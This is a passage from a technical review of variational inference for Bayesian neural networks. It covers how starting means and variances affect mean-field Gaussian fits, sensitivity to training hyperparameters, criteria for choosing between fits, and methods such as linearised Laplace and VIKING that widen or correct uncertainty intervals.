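| Starting means | Starting variances | Error, 1 hidden layer | Error, 5 hidden layers | Negative log-likelihood, 1 hidden layer | Negative log-likelihood, 5 hidden layers |
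|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer regression | From the regression | 0.683 | 0.668 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Zero | 1 (the prior) | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Zero | 1/inputs | 0.702 | 0.690 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Zero | 2/(inputs + outputs) | 0.695 | 0.682 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Random orthogonal matrix | 1/inputs | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Orthogonal matrix, rescaled using the data | 1/inputs | 0.736 | 0.703 | 1.01 | 0.86 |

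The layer-by-layer start had the lowest error at both depths, but it was only about 2% lower than the next best. The likelihoods seem to leave out a constant of 0.92, which does not affect the comparison between starts. On a second dataset, Power Plant, the start hardly mattered. With one hidden layer, all six errors were between 0.243 and 0.245, so they varied less between starts than between splits.

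The starting points also differed in speed and final accuracy on classification tasks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with five hidden layers passed 95% accuracy within 1,000 steps from the layer-by-layer start, much sooner than from the others. The final error rate was 3.6% from that start, against 3.7% to 4.1% from the others. The difference was larger on a dataset of brain recordings, where the layer-by-layer start led to an error rate of 6.7%, against 8.9% to 12.8% for the four other starts that converged.

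### Starts that lead back to the prior

The start mattered most in convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* tried the six starts on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Training returned to the prior from all three starts with zero means, but succeeded from all three with non-zero means. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the layer-by-layer start gave an error rate of 35.0%, and the two orthogonal starts gave 37.8% and 38.5%.

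Two of the six starts share a variance of 1/inputs and differ only in their means, which are zero in one and a random orthogonal matrix in the other. LeNet-5 learned with the orthogonal means but not with the zero means. On Protein, the zero means gave the lower error at both depths, so the better choice depends on the network and the data.

Initialising the means at zero can stall training because the likelihood at first has little influence on the means in earlier layers, while the KL term pulls every weight towards the prior. But LeNet-5 did train from other initialisations with the same objective, so the return to the prior was not inevitable. The comparison reports test scores but not final ELBOs, so it doesn't show which solution is better under that objective.

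The paper's experiments on larger networks changed more than the initialisation, so their good results cannot be credited to initialisation alone. For AlexNet, which has over a million weights, the prior variances were also optimised. For VGG16, the KL weight rose gradually from almost zero and never exceeded 0.1.

*An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) found a similar failure in deep Gaussian processes. In these models, variational inference fits a Gaussian to each layer's function values at a small set of inputs, called inducing points, rather than to network weights. Most software initialises the means of these values at zero. If the prior mean of every layer is also zero, training can end in a bad local optimum where the fitted Gaussian equals the prior and the model treats all variation in the data as noise.

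Practitioners usually avoid this by giving each inner layer a linear prior mean, so that the layer passes its input on almost unchanged. The usual justification is that a deep stack of zero-mean layers loses information about its inputs. The 2026 paper argues that the linear mean helps instead by making the optimisation easier at the start.

To test this explanation, the researchers kept the zero-mean prior and changed only the initialisation. They set the means at the inducing points so that each inner layer initially passed on its input and the last layer predicted the measurements. This initialisation prevented the collapse on synthetic data and eight UCI datasets. It predicted about as well as the linear prior mean, and sometimes better.

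In the deep Gaussian processes, a better fit existed, but optimisation from the usual initialisation failed to reach it. This result may not carry over directly to neural networks, particularly if the modeller fixes the noise level, because the model can then no longer account for the data by raising its noise estimate. In very wide tanh networks, a better initialisation could not help in the same way, because the best mean-field Gaussian is close to the prior.

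### Starting from a well-calibrated fit

Other experiments start from a good solution and test whether training on the ELBO preserves it. Foong and colleagues did this for in-between uncertainty, using a mean-field network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which is flexible enough to represent such uncertainty.

They drew the data from the limiting Gaussian process and gave the model the true noise variance, so neither a mismatched prior nor a wrong noise level could explain a poor fit. The exact posterior of the Gaussian process served as the reference. Training then had three stages:

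1. For 50,000 steps, they minimised only the squared difference between the network's mean and variance and those of the reference.
2. They gradually replaced this loss with the negative ELBO. The first 10,000 steps of this stage used 90% of the old loss and 10% of the new one, the next 10,000 used 80% and 20%, and so on.
3. For the last 100,000 steps, they used the ELBO alone.

The gradual change was a precaution. The first stage ignores the KL term, so it can produce a Gaussian very far from the prior, and an abrupt switch would then start from an extremely poor ELBO.

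The final fit again lacked in-between uncertainty, so a poor starting point cannot fully explain why ordinary training fails to produce it. Training should have stayed near the well-calibrated fit if that fit had been a stable local optimum of the ELBO, so the objective is at least part of the cause. In Trippe and Turner's experiments, training likewise pruned hidden units even when it started at the true weights.

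The experiment shows only that training can move the Gaussian from a good fit to a worse one. It does not show that the final Gaussian is the best one available, or that every well-calibrated Gaussian is unstable under the ELBO. Many different Gaussians over the weights produce almost the same predictive mean and variance, and nothing in the first stage favoured one with a low KL divergence to the prior. A Gaussian with a lower divergence might have remained stable. The fit may also have moved away from the reference during the second stage, before training used the ELBO alone.

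Foong and colleagues also tried two starting standard deviations, 0.00001 and 0.0032, when comparing networks of different depths, and found no significant difference in the results. Each run took 100,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. With the $\rho$ parametrisation, a standard deviation could grow from 0.00001 to 1 in about 12,000 full-size steps, so the runs were probably long enough for the fit to stop depending on either starting value.

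### The starting variance in a large-scale optimiser

Shorter training relative to the speed of the variance updates can preserve the effect of the start. An ablation, an experiment that changes one setting at a time, shows this for an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, developed it to fit mean-field Gaussians to large networks at about the cost of ordinary training. For each weight, IVON stores a mean and a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss, known as the Hessian estimate. The standard deviation follows from

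$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which sets the prior. A larger starting value $h_0$ therefore means a smaller starting variance.

Shen and colleagues varied $h_0$ for ResNet-20, an image classifier with 272,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. For this network they set $\delta = 0.0002$ and $\lambda$ to the number of training images, 50,000, which gives the starting standard deviations in the table and a prior standard deviation of 0.32.

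| $h_0$ | Starting standard deviation | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 44.0% | 1.492 | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.062 | 82.8% | 0.561 | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.7% | 0.278 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 92.4% | 0.224 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | 92.6% | 0.233 | 0.015 |
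| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

With the widest start, the network learned nothing. It was as accurate as random guessing among ten classes, and its negative log-likelihood was $\log 10$, the value that results from giving each class a probability of 10%. Yet this run had the lowest calibration error in the table, because a classifier that is always 10% confident and right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated. At $h_0 = 0.002$, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so some runs must have learned well and others hardly at all.

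Starting with a narrower distribution than the best one harmed the uncertainty estimates much more than the accuracy. Raising $h_0$ from 0.5 to 5 reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points but increased calibration error fivefold. At $h_0 = 5$, the negative log-likelihood and calibration error were close to those that Shen and colleagues obtained in a separate comparison by using only the mean weights of a standard IVON run (0.256 and 0.034). A very narrow start thus removed most of the benefit of having a distribution over the weights.

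The start could persist because IVON updates $h$ slowly. With the published settings, each step keeps a fraction $1 - 10^{-5}$ of the old value, and 200 passes through the data in batches of 50 amount to 200,000 steps. The starting value therefore still has a weight of

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{200{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

in the final estimate, apart from a small correction term. If $h_0 = 5$, the start contributes about 0.68 to the final $h$, more than the entire starting value in the best run.

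Changing $h_0$ in this experiment affected both the variance and how fast the means moved, because IVON divides each update of the mean by $h + \delta$. An optional rescaling of the learning rate removes this effect from the first steps, but not from later ones if $h$ changes. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from the step size.

Shen and colleagues tuned the settings on ResNet-20, chose $h_0 = 0.5$, and used the same value for larger networks and two harder image datasets. In four of these tests, calibration error was between 0.019 and 0.049, well below that of ordinary training. For GPT-2 language models, however, they used $h_0 = 0.001$, the value at which ResNet-20 learned nothing, and limited the size of each update to keep training stable.

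### Narrow starts as the usual choice

The earlier *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) also found that narrow starts gave better accuracy, but it found a different effect on calibration. It compared starting standard deviations near zero with wide ones for the random factors that multiply the network's ordinary weights. The wide starts imitated dropout, which randomly switches off units with probability $p$. This noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, or 0.33 to 0.65 for the common rates of 0.1 to 0.3.

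The comparison covered 96 runs with different hyperparameters at each setting. Narrow, near-zero starts gave much better accuracy, slightly higher calibration error and about the same log-likelihood. The calibration result weakly supports the paper's earlier suggestion that a narrow start might lead to poor uncertainty estimates. The paper still recommended narrow starts, on the grounds that the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse calibration.

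Whether a starting standard deviation counts as "near zero" depends on the prior's width. The final models with Gaussian factors used a dropout rate of 0.001, which gives a starting standard deviation of 0.032. For CIFAR-10 the prior standard deviation was 0.1, so the narrow start was about a third as wide as the prior, and the wide starts would have been three to six times as wide as the prior. The poor accuracy of wide starts in this comparison may therefore not apply to starts that are as wide as the prior.

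Later work has mostly kept the variances small at the start. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, recommend a scale that depends on the structure of the model. They write each weight matrix as $W = AB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each, and fit a mean-field Gaussian to the entries of $A$ and $B$. Two entries of $W$ can then be correlated if they depend on the same entries of $A$ or $B$. For the entries of $A$ and $B$, they advise a starting standard deviation of

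$$\sigma_{\text{start}} = \eta\left(\frac{\sigma_W^2}{r}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \eta = 0.1 \text{ or } 0.01,$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the intended variance of an entry of $W$.

The fourth root arises because each entry of $W$ is a sum of $r$ products of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $B$. If all these entries were independent with mean zero and variance $v$, an entry of $W$ would have variance $rv^2$. Setting this equal to $\sigma_W^2$ gives $v = \sigma_W/\sqrt{r}$, and $\eta$ multiplies the square root of this variance.

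For $r = 15$ and $\sigma_W = 0.1$, that expression is 0.16, so the recommended start is 0.016 or 0.0016, depending on $\eta$. This choice matters much more than the rank, since raising the rank from 15 to 60 lowers the start by only 29%. If the data do not constrain an entry and its best standard deviation is 0.16, Adam needs about 2,300 full-size steps at a learning rate of 0.001 to reach that value from the larger start, and about 4,600 from the smaller one.

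## Why there is no simple rule for tuning these settings

A starting variance that works with one learning rate, prior and length of training can fail with another. In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025), Koermer and Klein of Los Alamos National Laboratory varied seven settings at once and scored the resulting fits to measure how strongly the settings depend on each other.

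Koermer and Klein simulated data from $x^3 - x^2 + 3$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and from a quadratic function of two inputs. Their networks had one hidden layer of tanh units, a mean-field Gaussian over the weights and a known noise level. They trained with two objectives, the standard one with an adjustable KL weight and another based on the α-Rényi divergence, which includes the KL divergence as a limiting case. For each combination of function and objective, they tried 750 settings spread evenly over the ranges, for a total of 3,000 fits. They scored each fit by root mean squared error (RMSE) and by the interval score, which penalises wide intervals and observations that fall outside them.

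### First-order and total sensitivity

To work out which settings mattered, Koermer and Klein fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings, and divided up the variance of its predictions. They report two numbers for each setting:

- The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one fixed this setting and let the others vary.
- The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if one fixed all the other settings and let only this one vary. It includes every interaction that involves the setting.

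The table gives both indices for the interval score, using the one-input function and the standard objective.

| Setting | Range | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Prior standard deviation | 0.32 to 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Training steps | 2,000 to 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Hidden units | 2 to 100 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| KL weight | 0.1 to 10 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
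| Weight draws per step | 1 to 25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Prior mean | −2 to 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.39, so interactions account for the other 61% of the variance. Interactions account for 72% with two inputs and about 80% with the α-Rényi divergence. The prior standard deviation has a first-order index of only 0.03, but its total index is the second highest in the table.

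### Why tuning one setting at a time fails

Suppose a model has two settings, each of which can be low or high. The interval score, where lower is better, is 2 if both are low, 1 if both are high and 5 if only one is high. Someone who starts with both low and changes one setting at a time sees the score rise from 2 to 5, so they change it back and never try both high. Each setting has a first-order index of 0.02 and a total index of 0.98, because the interaction between them accounts for 96% of the variance in the score.

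Trying every combination avoids this problem but soon requires too much computation. Five values for each of seven settings give 78,125 combinations, whereas changing one setting at a time takes 29 runs.

The best learning rate depends on both the number of weight draws per step and the number of training steps. Fewer draws make the gradient noisier, and Wenger and colleagues found that training with a single draw is unstable unless the learning rate is small enough. A smaller learning rate then gives worse results for a fixed number of steps, but they closed this gap by training for longer or by adding momentum.

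The KL weight and the prior standard deviation also interact. The KL term pulls each weight's mean towards the prior mean with a strength proportional to the KL weight divided by the prior variance. This pull is the same for a KL weight of 0.1 with a prior standard deviation of 0.32 and for a KL weight of 10 with a prior standard deviation of 3.2. But the part of the KL term that stops the weight distribution from collapsing is 100 times stronger in the second case, so the two fits can have very different intervals. Koermer and Klein expected this interaction but did not calculate indices for individual pairs of settings.

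Their best and worst fits to the one-input function show how little a single setting reveals. All four used the standard objective.

| Fit | RMSE | Interval score | KL weight | Prior standard deviation | Hidden units | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best interval score | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 6 | 10,821 | 0.0226 |
| Best RMSE | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 61 | 17,030 | 0.0075 |
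| Worst interval score | 1.39 | 30.31 | 4.36 | 1.70 | 97 | 2,611 | 0.0006 |
| Worst RMSE | 2.56 | 6.52 | 6.65 | 1.27 | 99 | 13,869 | 0.2489 |

The two best fits have almost the same scores, although one network has ten times as many hidden units as the other and more than twice the prior standard deviation. The fit with the best RMSE and the fit with the worst interval score have nearly the same prior standard deviation.

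On average across the other settings, a lower KL weight gave better scores on both functions, and the best value was the lowest one tried. More training steps and more weight draws also helped. But the best prior standard deviation was near 1 for one function and at the bottom of the range for the other. Some of these patterns changed with the α-Rényi divergence, where fewer weight draws gave better scores. A value that is best on average may also be wrong for a particular combination of settings.

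Koermer and Klein recommend a systematic search, for example by trying random combinations or using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination based on earlier results. If time is short, they would start with the learning rate, the number of steps and the architecture. They varied the network's width but used only tanh units. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bernhard Klein (2025) reports that the activation function also strongly affects convergence and uncertainty estimates, so a full search would have at least one more setting to vary.

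### What the indices leave out

Sensitivity indices depend on the range over which each setting is varied. The learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 and the prior standard deviation by a factor of ten, which may partly explain why the learning rate ranks first. The 750 points are also sparse in seven dimensions, equivalent to a grid with fewer than three values per setting, so the indices rely heavily on the statistical model that estimates results for untested combinations.

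They also provide little information about overconfidence. The fit with the worst interval score was a flat line with a very wide interval, and such failures dominate the variance of the score. Koermer and Klein rescaled the data to a standard deviation of about 1, which makes the noise standard deviation about 0.15. Suppose a fitted curve is off by 0.15 everywhere and its function interval has almost no width. The function interval misses the true curve at every input, but the fit's 95% observation interval scores only about 1.1, compared with 0.7 for the true curve. That difference is tiny compared with a score of 30.

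The training inputs had no deliberate gap, and the test inputs came from the same range. A setting that makes intervals too narrow between clusters of training inputs could therefore look harmless.

The starting mean and starting covariance are not among the seven settings, but the starting covariance may still have varied. The study used the torchbnn package, whose source code (bayesian-neural-network-pytorch) sets each weight's starting standard deviation to the prior standard deviation. Unless Koermer and Klein overrode this default, raising the prior standard deviation tenfold raised the starting standard deviation by the same factor. The total index of 0.47 would then combine the effects of both.

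This could explain the very wide fit. With 97 hidden units and a starting standard deviation of 1.70 for every weight, the curve would start with a standard deviation of about 13. That run had the lowest learning rate and the fewest steps of the four, so training may have ended before the interval had narrowed. Its high KL weight would also have kept the network's weights near the prior.

The package treats the mean differently, drawing the starting means from a range centred on zero whatever the prior mean is. With a prior mean of −2 and a prior standard deviation of 0.32, each weight would start about six prior standard deviations from the prior mean and add about 20 to the KL term. The index for the prior mean therefore does not measure the effect of moving the starting mean.

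The index for the prior standard deviation would mean something different in other packages. UQpy has a default prior standard deviation of 0.1 and starts $\rho$ near −3, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 under the Bayes by Backprop formula. Torch Uncertainty's *BayesLinear* has the same default prior but starts $\rho$ at −7, which gives about 0.0009 under that formula. In both packages, the user can change the prior without changing the starting value.

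### How to choose between fits

A search over settings also needs a criterion for choosing the best fit. The ELBO, held-out log-likelihood, RMSE and interval score are candidates, but none of them can detect that a fit has missed a curve where there are no measurements.

The ELBO can be computed without held-out data. Among runs with the same model and data, the one with the highest ELBO gives the approximation closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence. The ELBO is therefore a reasonable way to compare starting values, learning rates and numbers of steps, although even the closest Gaussian can give poor intervals.

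The ELBO is less reliable for choosing the prior or the size of the network, because it equals $\log p(D)$ minus the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, and both terms change with the model. A model can therefore have a higher ELBO because its posterior is easier to approximate. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) cites both theoretical guarantees for choosing models by the ELBO and a warning that theory does not justify it. In the paper's own example, an image classifier with over a million weights trained on 1,000 pictures, the fit with the highest ELBO had an accuracy of 28.6%, while one with a lower ELBO reached 87.3%.

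The weighted objective cannot be used to choose the KL weight. Since the KL term is never negative, lowering its weight never makes the objective worse, so the lowest weight always gives the best value.

The other three criteria use held-out measurements, so they depend on where those measurements are. Suppose two fits are identical at the clusters of data, where their curve is correct and has a standard deviation of 0.05. In the gap between the clusters, both curves are 0.5 below the true one. One fit gives the curve a standard deviation of 0.1 there, and the other gives it 0.4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the expected scores, using 95% observation intervals.

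| Criterion | At the clusters, both fits | In the gap, narrow fit | In the gap, wide fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | 0.87 | −5.46 | −0.80 |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 9.48 | 1.62 |

A random validation set would contain only points from the clusters, where the two fits score the same on every criterion. If the validation set includes measurements from the gap, RMSE shows that the curve is wrong there, but not that one interval is too narrow. The wide fit scores better on both log-likelihood and the interval score.

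One can imitate a gap by holding out a block of inputs, as Foong and colleagues did with the middle third of each dataset. This tests whether a combination of settings tends to produce narrow intervals in gaps, but it can't check the interval in a real gap. It can also favour a fit whose intervals are too narrow, because narrow intervals score better if the fitted curve happens to be right across the held-out block. This is how probabilistic backpropagation got a higher test log-likelihood than HMC in the comparison by Yao and colleagues.

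Yao and colleagues also tried choosing among their 20 random starts by the ELBO instead of the validation log-likelihood. This made no visible difference, and mean-field intervals were still too narrow where data were sparse.

They then started three of the methods, including Bayes by Backprop, from the average of the weights that HMC had sampled, and the results were again similar. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the average of weight vectors from different parts of a posterior may not be a good weight vector. For one of the tasks, they built a Gaussian from the mean and full covariance of the HMC samples, and its predictions were very different from those of HMC.

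### How far a single run can mislead

Koermer and Klein's indices leave out random differences between runs with the same settings. A practitioner who runs each combination once cannot separate these differences from the effects of the settings.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for several methods, including Bayes by Backprop, in *A Tale of Two Variances*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on six regression datasets, with 10 to 2,000 training points and 50 runs at each size. Their main metric was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predictive distribution with each test measurement and is lower for better predictions.

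They reported the typical difference between a single run and the average of the 50 runs, as a percentage of that average. For Bayes by Backprop, this difference peaked at between 9.3% and 25.1% on four datasets, with 10 to 20 training points on three of them and 30 on the other. On the fifth dataset, Protein, it peaked at 560.5%, with 200 training points.

One failed run could account for the Protein figure. The 50 scores had a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 14.09, which is what 49 scores near 0.5 and one near 100 would give. Zhan and colleagues also attribute the result to a few runs in which training diverged. Someone who trained the network only once would therefore probably have missed the problem, but if that run had diverged, they would have judged a good combination of settings useless.

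Each run used a new random sample of training data as well as a new initialisation, so changing only the random seed would probably have caused less variation. The scores also varied less with more data, and with 2,000 training points their standard deviation was 0.01 or less on all six datasets. But the test points were a random sample of each dataset, so stable scores do not show that the intervals are stable in gaps in the training data.

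### Learning rates that transfer between networks

Some rules shorten parts of the search. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, so a wider network needs a new search. Wenger and colleagues avoided this by adapting the maximal update parametrisation, a method from ordinary networks. It scales each layer's starting values and learning rate with its width so that the hidden units keep learning useful features as width increases.

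In their Gaussian, the random part of each weight is a sum with one term for each column of the covariance factor $S$. They divide this sum by the square root of the number of columns to keep its size stable, then apply the scaling rules to both $\mu$ and $S$.

In tests on image classifiers with two hidden layers, the best learning rate found at a width of 128 also worked well in wider networks with the new scaling. With standard scaling, reusing the learning rate from width 128 gave poor accuracy at widths above 256.

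The method still requires one search, on the small network. The user also has to choose the number of steps, the number of columns in $S$ and the starting covariance. Without a KL term, there is no KL weight to tune, but the starting covariance takes the place of the prior, so the user still has to set the prior's width. Wenger and colleagues judged the transfer by accuracy, so it is unclear whether the learning rate that transfers is the best one for intervals.

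### KL annealing

KL annealing raises the KL weight gradually during training, usually from near zero to 1, as Hinton and van Camp did in 1993. The final objective is then the standard ELBO, so annealing does not change which Gaussian is optimal, but it can help training reach a better Gaussian than it otherwise would.

KL annealing also requires choosing the initial KL weight, how fast it increases and its final value. The learning rate, the prior and the starting variances still need to be chosen too. The annealing settings interact with the length of training, because only the KL term widens the distribution of a network weight that the data do not constrain. If the KL weight rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, its sum over all steps is three quarters of what it would be without annealing. With plain gradient descent and small starting variances, the final intervals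 may then be narrower than without annealing unless training runs for longer.

### A fixed weight for the likelihood

Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the balance between fit and prior. Their data-emphasised ELBO multiplies the log-likelihood by $P/N$, where $P$ is the number of weights and $N$ is the number of training examples. This has the same optimum as multiplying the KL term by $N/P$, and the same effect as copying the dataset until it has $P$ examples.

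This objective makes it possible to learn the prior variance during training without a validation set. On 50,000 images, the method took 2.2 hours, while a search over 36 combinations of two prior settings, with four learning rates for each combination, took 88.5 hours for an ordinary network with fixed weights. The method's accuracy was comparable or better across several image and text datasets.

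The formula comes from a linear model and a Gaussian that gives every weight the same variance, $\sigma_q^2$. If the prior variance of each weight is 1, and the prior variance of the curve is also 1 at every input, the best values are approximately

$$\text{standard ELBO: } \sigma_q^2 = \frac{P}{N/s^2 + P}, \qquad \text{data-emphasised: } \sigma_q^2 = \frac{1}{1/s^2 + 1}.$$

With 20 measurements and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard ELBO gives a variance of 0.34 for 1,024 weights and 0.998 for a million, the latter being almost the same as the prior variance. The data-emphasised version gives 0.0099 for any number of weights.

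In this model, the curve's variance is about $\sigma_q^2$ at every input, so the data-emphasised 95% function interval is about ±0.20 everywhere. That width is reasonable near the data. Far from the data, the exact posterior returns to the prior and its 95% interval is ±1.96, so the approximate interval contains only about 15% of the exact posterior probability. Harvey and colleagues saw the same problem in their regression experiment, where the variance was about right near the data but too small further away.

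A mean-field Gaussian can give different weights different variances, and Harvey and colleagues expect the formula to work reasonably well for it too. The earlier example has 1,000 linear hidden units, and therefore 2,000 weights, and ten measurements, so the formula would give a KL weight of 0.005. The best mean-field interval is then 2.98 ± 0.98. It contains the true value of 2.6, but it is wider than the limiting Gaussian process's interval of 2.73 ± 0.59 and is centred close to the least-squares estimate of 3.

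The user still has to choose the learning rate by trial. Harvey and colleagues train with four candidate rates and keep the one that gives the best value of their objective on the training data. The user also has to choose the number of steps, the architecture and the starting values. Harvey and colleagues suggest that $P/N$ itself may need adjusting for tasks that rely heavily on data augmentation.

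## Methods that widen or correct the intervals

Good training settings and better initialisation, such as the layer-by-layer regressions, can help training reach a good Gaussian approximation. Even then, a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent correlations between weights, and no single Gaussian can have more than one peak. Other methods change the Gaussian, combine several fits or adjust the interval after training, but each leaves some causes of overconfidence in place.

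### Linearised Laplace

The linearised Laplace approximation uses a full-covariance Gaussian that does not come from the ELBO. It starts from an ordinary trained network and works out how far the weights could move without spoiling the fit:

1. Train the network in the usual way to find the most probable weight vector, $\hat{w}$.
2. At each training input $x_n$, compute the gradient $g(x_n)$ of the network's output with respect to the weights.
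3. With prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ and noise variance $s^2$, form the covariance matrix
$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^{\top} + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$
4. Replace the network with its linear approximation, $f_w(x) \approx f_{\hat{w}}(x) + g(x)^{\top}(w - \hat{w})$.

The 95% function interval is then $f_{\hat{w}}(x) \pm 1.96\sqrt{g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,g(x)}$.

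The one-unit network $f(x) = w\max(0, x - k)$, with many measurements near (−1, 0) and (1, 1), shows why the linearised interval can widen in the gap between clusters. Suppose training gives a slope of $w = 1$ and a kink at $k = 0$, and both have a prior standard deviation of 1. If the slope rises by 0.1, the kink must move right by about 0.1 for the curve to keep fitting the measurements at $x = 1$. Together, these changes lower the curve by about 0.05 at $x = 0.5$. The linearised interval therefore has almost no width at the clusters but extends 0.69 either side of the curve at $x = 0.5$. A mean-field Gaussian fitted to the same linear model would give very narrow intervals at all three inputs.

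The example also shows a problem with ReLU units. The gradient jumps at the kink, so the interval has no width just to the left of the kink but extends 1.39 above and below the prediction just to the right. Foong, Li and colleagues saw similar jumps, so they used tanh units for their main Laplace tests.

On their noisy sine wave, linearised Laplace gave intervals like HMC's, narrow at the two clusters and wider between them. They also ran it on the real datasets from which they had held out the middle third. The table gives average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

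| Method | Energy, random test set | Energy, middle third | Naval, random test set | Naval, middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |
| Laplace without linearisation | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 |

Linearised Laplace was at least as good as the mean-field Gaussian on the random test sets and far better in the gaps, although the mean-field score for the Energy gap has a standard error of 59. Linearised Laplace still scored poorly in the Naval gap, at −15.66. A Gaussian prediction would score about that if every measurement were between six and seven predictive standard deviations from the predicted value.

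Without linearisation, the method draws weights from the same Gaussian but runs them through the original network. Many draws lie so far from $\hat{w}$ that the linear approximation fails and the curves miss the training data. On the sine wave, the error bars filled the whole plot.

The most computationally demanding step is inverting a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the computation by eight, so the exact method suits only small networks. The method also centres its intervals on the curve predicted by the ordinary trained network and covers only one peak of the posterior.

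### Two variances for two kinds of direction

As the noise variance in step 3 shrinks to zero, the Gaussian loses all its variance in the directions of weight space that change any training prediction, and keeps the prior variance in the other directions. The projection posterior, which Fadel and colleagues credit to Miani and colleagues, is a Gaussian of this kind centred on a trained network. It is the exact posterior for a linear model with noise-free measurements. With noisy measurements, its intervals for the function have zero width at the training inputs, so they are overconfident there.

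VIKING, the method of Fadel and colleagues, adds a variance for the informed directions and trains the mean as well. Its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\,UU^{\top} + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2\,(I - UU^{\top}),$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the uninformed directions. To draw a weight vector, the algorithm splits standard normal noise into its uninformed and informed parts, multiplies them by $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{im}}$, and adds both to the mean.

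Two variances can be enough to correct a mean-field fit. In the two-weight linear model with measurements only at (1, −1), the exact posterior has a variance of 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). VIKING can match both and so reproduce the correlation of 0.9 between the weights. The projection posterior would match the first variance but set the second to zero.

With more weights, the approximation uses one variance for all the informed directions. If the exact variances in two of them are 0.1 and 0.001, the ELBO is highest when $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$ equals their harmonic mean, about 0.002, which is 50 times too small for the first direction. The approximation can therefore still be overconfident in directions where the data provide only a little information.

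The width away from the data also needs care. Fadel and colleagues set the prior variance equal to $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$ and learn it during training. If the uninformed directions had no effect at all on the likelihood, the KL term would be smallest at

$$\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{im}}^2 + \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{K},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean weight vector and $K$ the number of informed directions. In a large network, new training points usually increase $K$. If the mean weights stayed about the same size, extra points at the clusters could then narrow the interval in a gap about which they provide no information.

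Fadel and colleagues illustrated VIKING on ten noisy points from a sine wave, in two groups of five with a gap between them. VIKING's curves varied more near the edge of the data and beyond, while IVON, the mean-field optimiser, fitted the points well but gave uninformative uncertainty estimates. They did not measure coverage or compare either method with HMC. IVON's settings may also have contributed to the difference. Its standard deviations started at about 0.08, and at the update rate that Shen and colleagues used for images, about 95% of the starting Hessian estimate would remain after 5,000 steps.

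The main tests were on image classification. The table gives results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10.

| Method | SVHN accuracy | SVHN negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 94.7% | 0.201 | 82.4% | 0.536 |
| IVON | 94.3% | 0.302 | 83.5% | 0.817 |
| Projection posterior | 94.9% | 0.191 | 85.5% | 2.643 |
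| VIKING | 96.0% | 0.177 | 87.7% | 0.407 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.5% | 0.231 | 91.9% | 0.486 |

VIKING had the best negative log-likelihood of these five methods on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the projection posterior scored worse than the 2.303 that comes from giving every class a probability of 10%, possibly because larger steps can damage the fit even in directions where tiny steps leave it unchanged.

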